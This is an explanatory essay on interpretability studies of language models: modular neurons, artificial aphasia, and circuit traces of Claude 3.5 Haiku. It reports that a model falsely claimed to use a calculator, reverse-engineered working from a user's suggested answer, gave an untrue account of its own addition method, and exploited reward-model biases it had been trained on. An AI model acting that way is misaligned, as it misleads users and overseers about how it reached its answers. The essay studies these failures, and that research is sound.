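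Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided much of this problem by choosing neurons for their estimated effect on the answer. They used 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the most important 0.1% of neurons, replaced their values with those from a version of the problem with a different answer, and tested the model on the other tasks.

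| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on other kinds of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Damaging the language neurons introduced grammatical errors but largely spared the reasoning, while damaging the physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This double dissociation is based on averages over many tasks rather than hand-picked cases.

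Han and colleagues also found that tasks of the same kind shared neurons, with an overlap of 12.9% compared with 3.0% across kinds. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle did not find this. The difference may arise because Han and colleagues' larger models are better organised. But some of their tasks were closely related, which would raise the overlap within a group. Three of the eight language tasks tested agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these", and nine of the 20 tasks in the second group were arithmetic. In Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle's smaller study, naming a capital and naming its country overlapped by 0.43, far more than other pairs. Task similarity can't explain why damage spread so little between groups, a finding on which the two studies largely agree.

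GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. The comparison includes only one weak model, but it suggests that mechanisms for grammar and reasoning don't merge as models learn to reason.

Other researchers have tried to reproduce the symptoms of human brain damage in language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for damage that produces broken grammar (as in Broca's aphasia), incoherent meaning (as in Wernicke's) or aphasia of any kind. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Because a classifier of aphasic text guided the search towards these symptoms, its success shows that such damage is possible, but not that the models have a natural division between grammar and meaning. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares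 the effects of damaging different types of component. Damage to feed-forward layers made text vague and formulaic and caused it to drift from the prompt, while damage to attention produced a different pattern of symptoms.

None of this damaged text resembles a convincing wrong answer. A reader would notice its incoherence or vagueness at once, whereas ChatGPT's failed proof for Larry Guth's problem was coherent and specific.

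### Tracing a single answer

A convincing wrong answer is usually the right kind of answer with the wrong content, such as a real city that isn't the capital when the question asks for a capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found separate pathways for the kind of answer and its content in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the answer, then tested the trace by changing those features in the original model.

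Researchers asked a language model to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with others that prompted the model to name a capital, led it to answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the capitals of other states, which are wrong but plausible answers. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give completions that weren't capitals. In this one example, the features that made the answer plausible were therefore partly separate from those that made it correct.

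Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism that affects whether the model answers a question. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. This works well if the model has learned the relevant fact, but it can produce a wrong answer if the model has learned the name and not the fact. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and credited that person with a paper that other people had written. By changing these features directly, Lindsey and colleagues could make the model answer questions it had no information about, or decline ones it could answer.

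The invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation could have a similar cause, though nobody has traced them. If so, having separate mechanisms for recognising a name and retrieving facts about the person would be enough to produce them, and the model would not have needed a special ability to deceive.

### Calculations performed and calculations feigned

A model's written working can look the same whether or not the model did the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples.

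In the first example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The trace used the square root of 64, which is 8, to reach the correct answer of 0.8. When the researchers varied an answer suggested by the user, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but still found that the square root of 64 was 8 and gave the right answer.

In the second case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a number. The trace showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, but they acknowledge that the model could have done some calculation that did not appear in the trace. It might, for instance, have favoured numbers near 1 or −1, where the cosine of a random angle is most likely to fall.

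In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The trace showed the model working backwards from the user's answer. Features for 4 combined with features for dividing by 5 to produce 0.8, which the model then presented as the cosine. Suppressing these features moved the model's output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working led to the new answer.

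The model therefore wrote 0.8 in the first example because it had found a square root, and in the third because the user had suggested 4. Checking the number wouldn't necessarily expose the difference, since the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. The researchers found the problem by changing the user's suggestion but not the question.

In the third example, the model divided 4 by 5 correctly but applied this ordinary arithmetic skill to the wrong problem. This looks more like a difference in propensity than in capability, and it doesn't suggest that the model has a separate mechanism for faking calculations.

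In a fourth example, the model gave a correct answer but a false explanation. It added 36 and 59 using two pathways at once. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the user asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

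Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas training shaped its addition pathways to produce right answers. The correct answer and the convincing explanation therefore plausibly come from separate mechanisms. However, the researchers traced only how the model produced the answer, 95, so the mechanism behind the explanation remains unknown.

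The same trace is also evidence that models reuse some arithmetic across formats. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. It helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began.

These examples are a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even those traces capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads focus on one part of a prompt and not another, so it can't show why the model used the user's suggestion.

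### The search for a circuit that persuades

Nobody seems to have isolated a circuit for sounding expert. Grammar is a small part of persuasion, and most of the tasks in these studies are too short to include an argument. Han and colleagues found that social reasoning uses largely different neurons from mathematics and logic. This is relevant because persuasion draws on social reasoning, but their social tasks were simple, such as working out how someone feels after winning a competition.

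In the closest example, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for answers that urge people to vote. They trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others as well. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of the conversations they tested, whatever the subject. When they gave the model the same short texts outside a conversation, the feature was active in only one.

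When a user asked for the top law schools, the model listed five. It then advised the user in 42% of samples to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime, and in 56% to vote. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut these rates to 6% and 0%. A mechanism for pleasing the judge can therefore be partly separate from the one that supplies an answer's content, at least in a model trained to have such a goal.

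Even here the separation was incomplete. The researchers had also trained the model to add chocolate to recipes, and it recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the push towards that answer came directly from cooking features, through pathways that bypassed the bias features. Training had built the judge's preference into how the model handled cooking. If ordinary RLHF does the same with other subjects, persuasion may not have a single circuit.

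A complete map of a model's mechanisms would show whether fluent form and factual reasoning rely on separate circuits, but the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer make such a map their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months, partly because of a growing need to understand why current models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves readers with less written reasoning to check.
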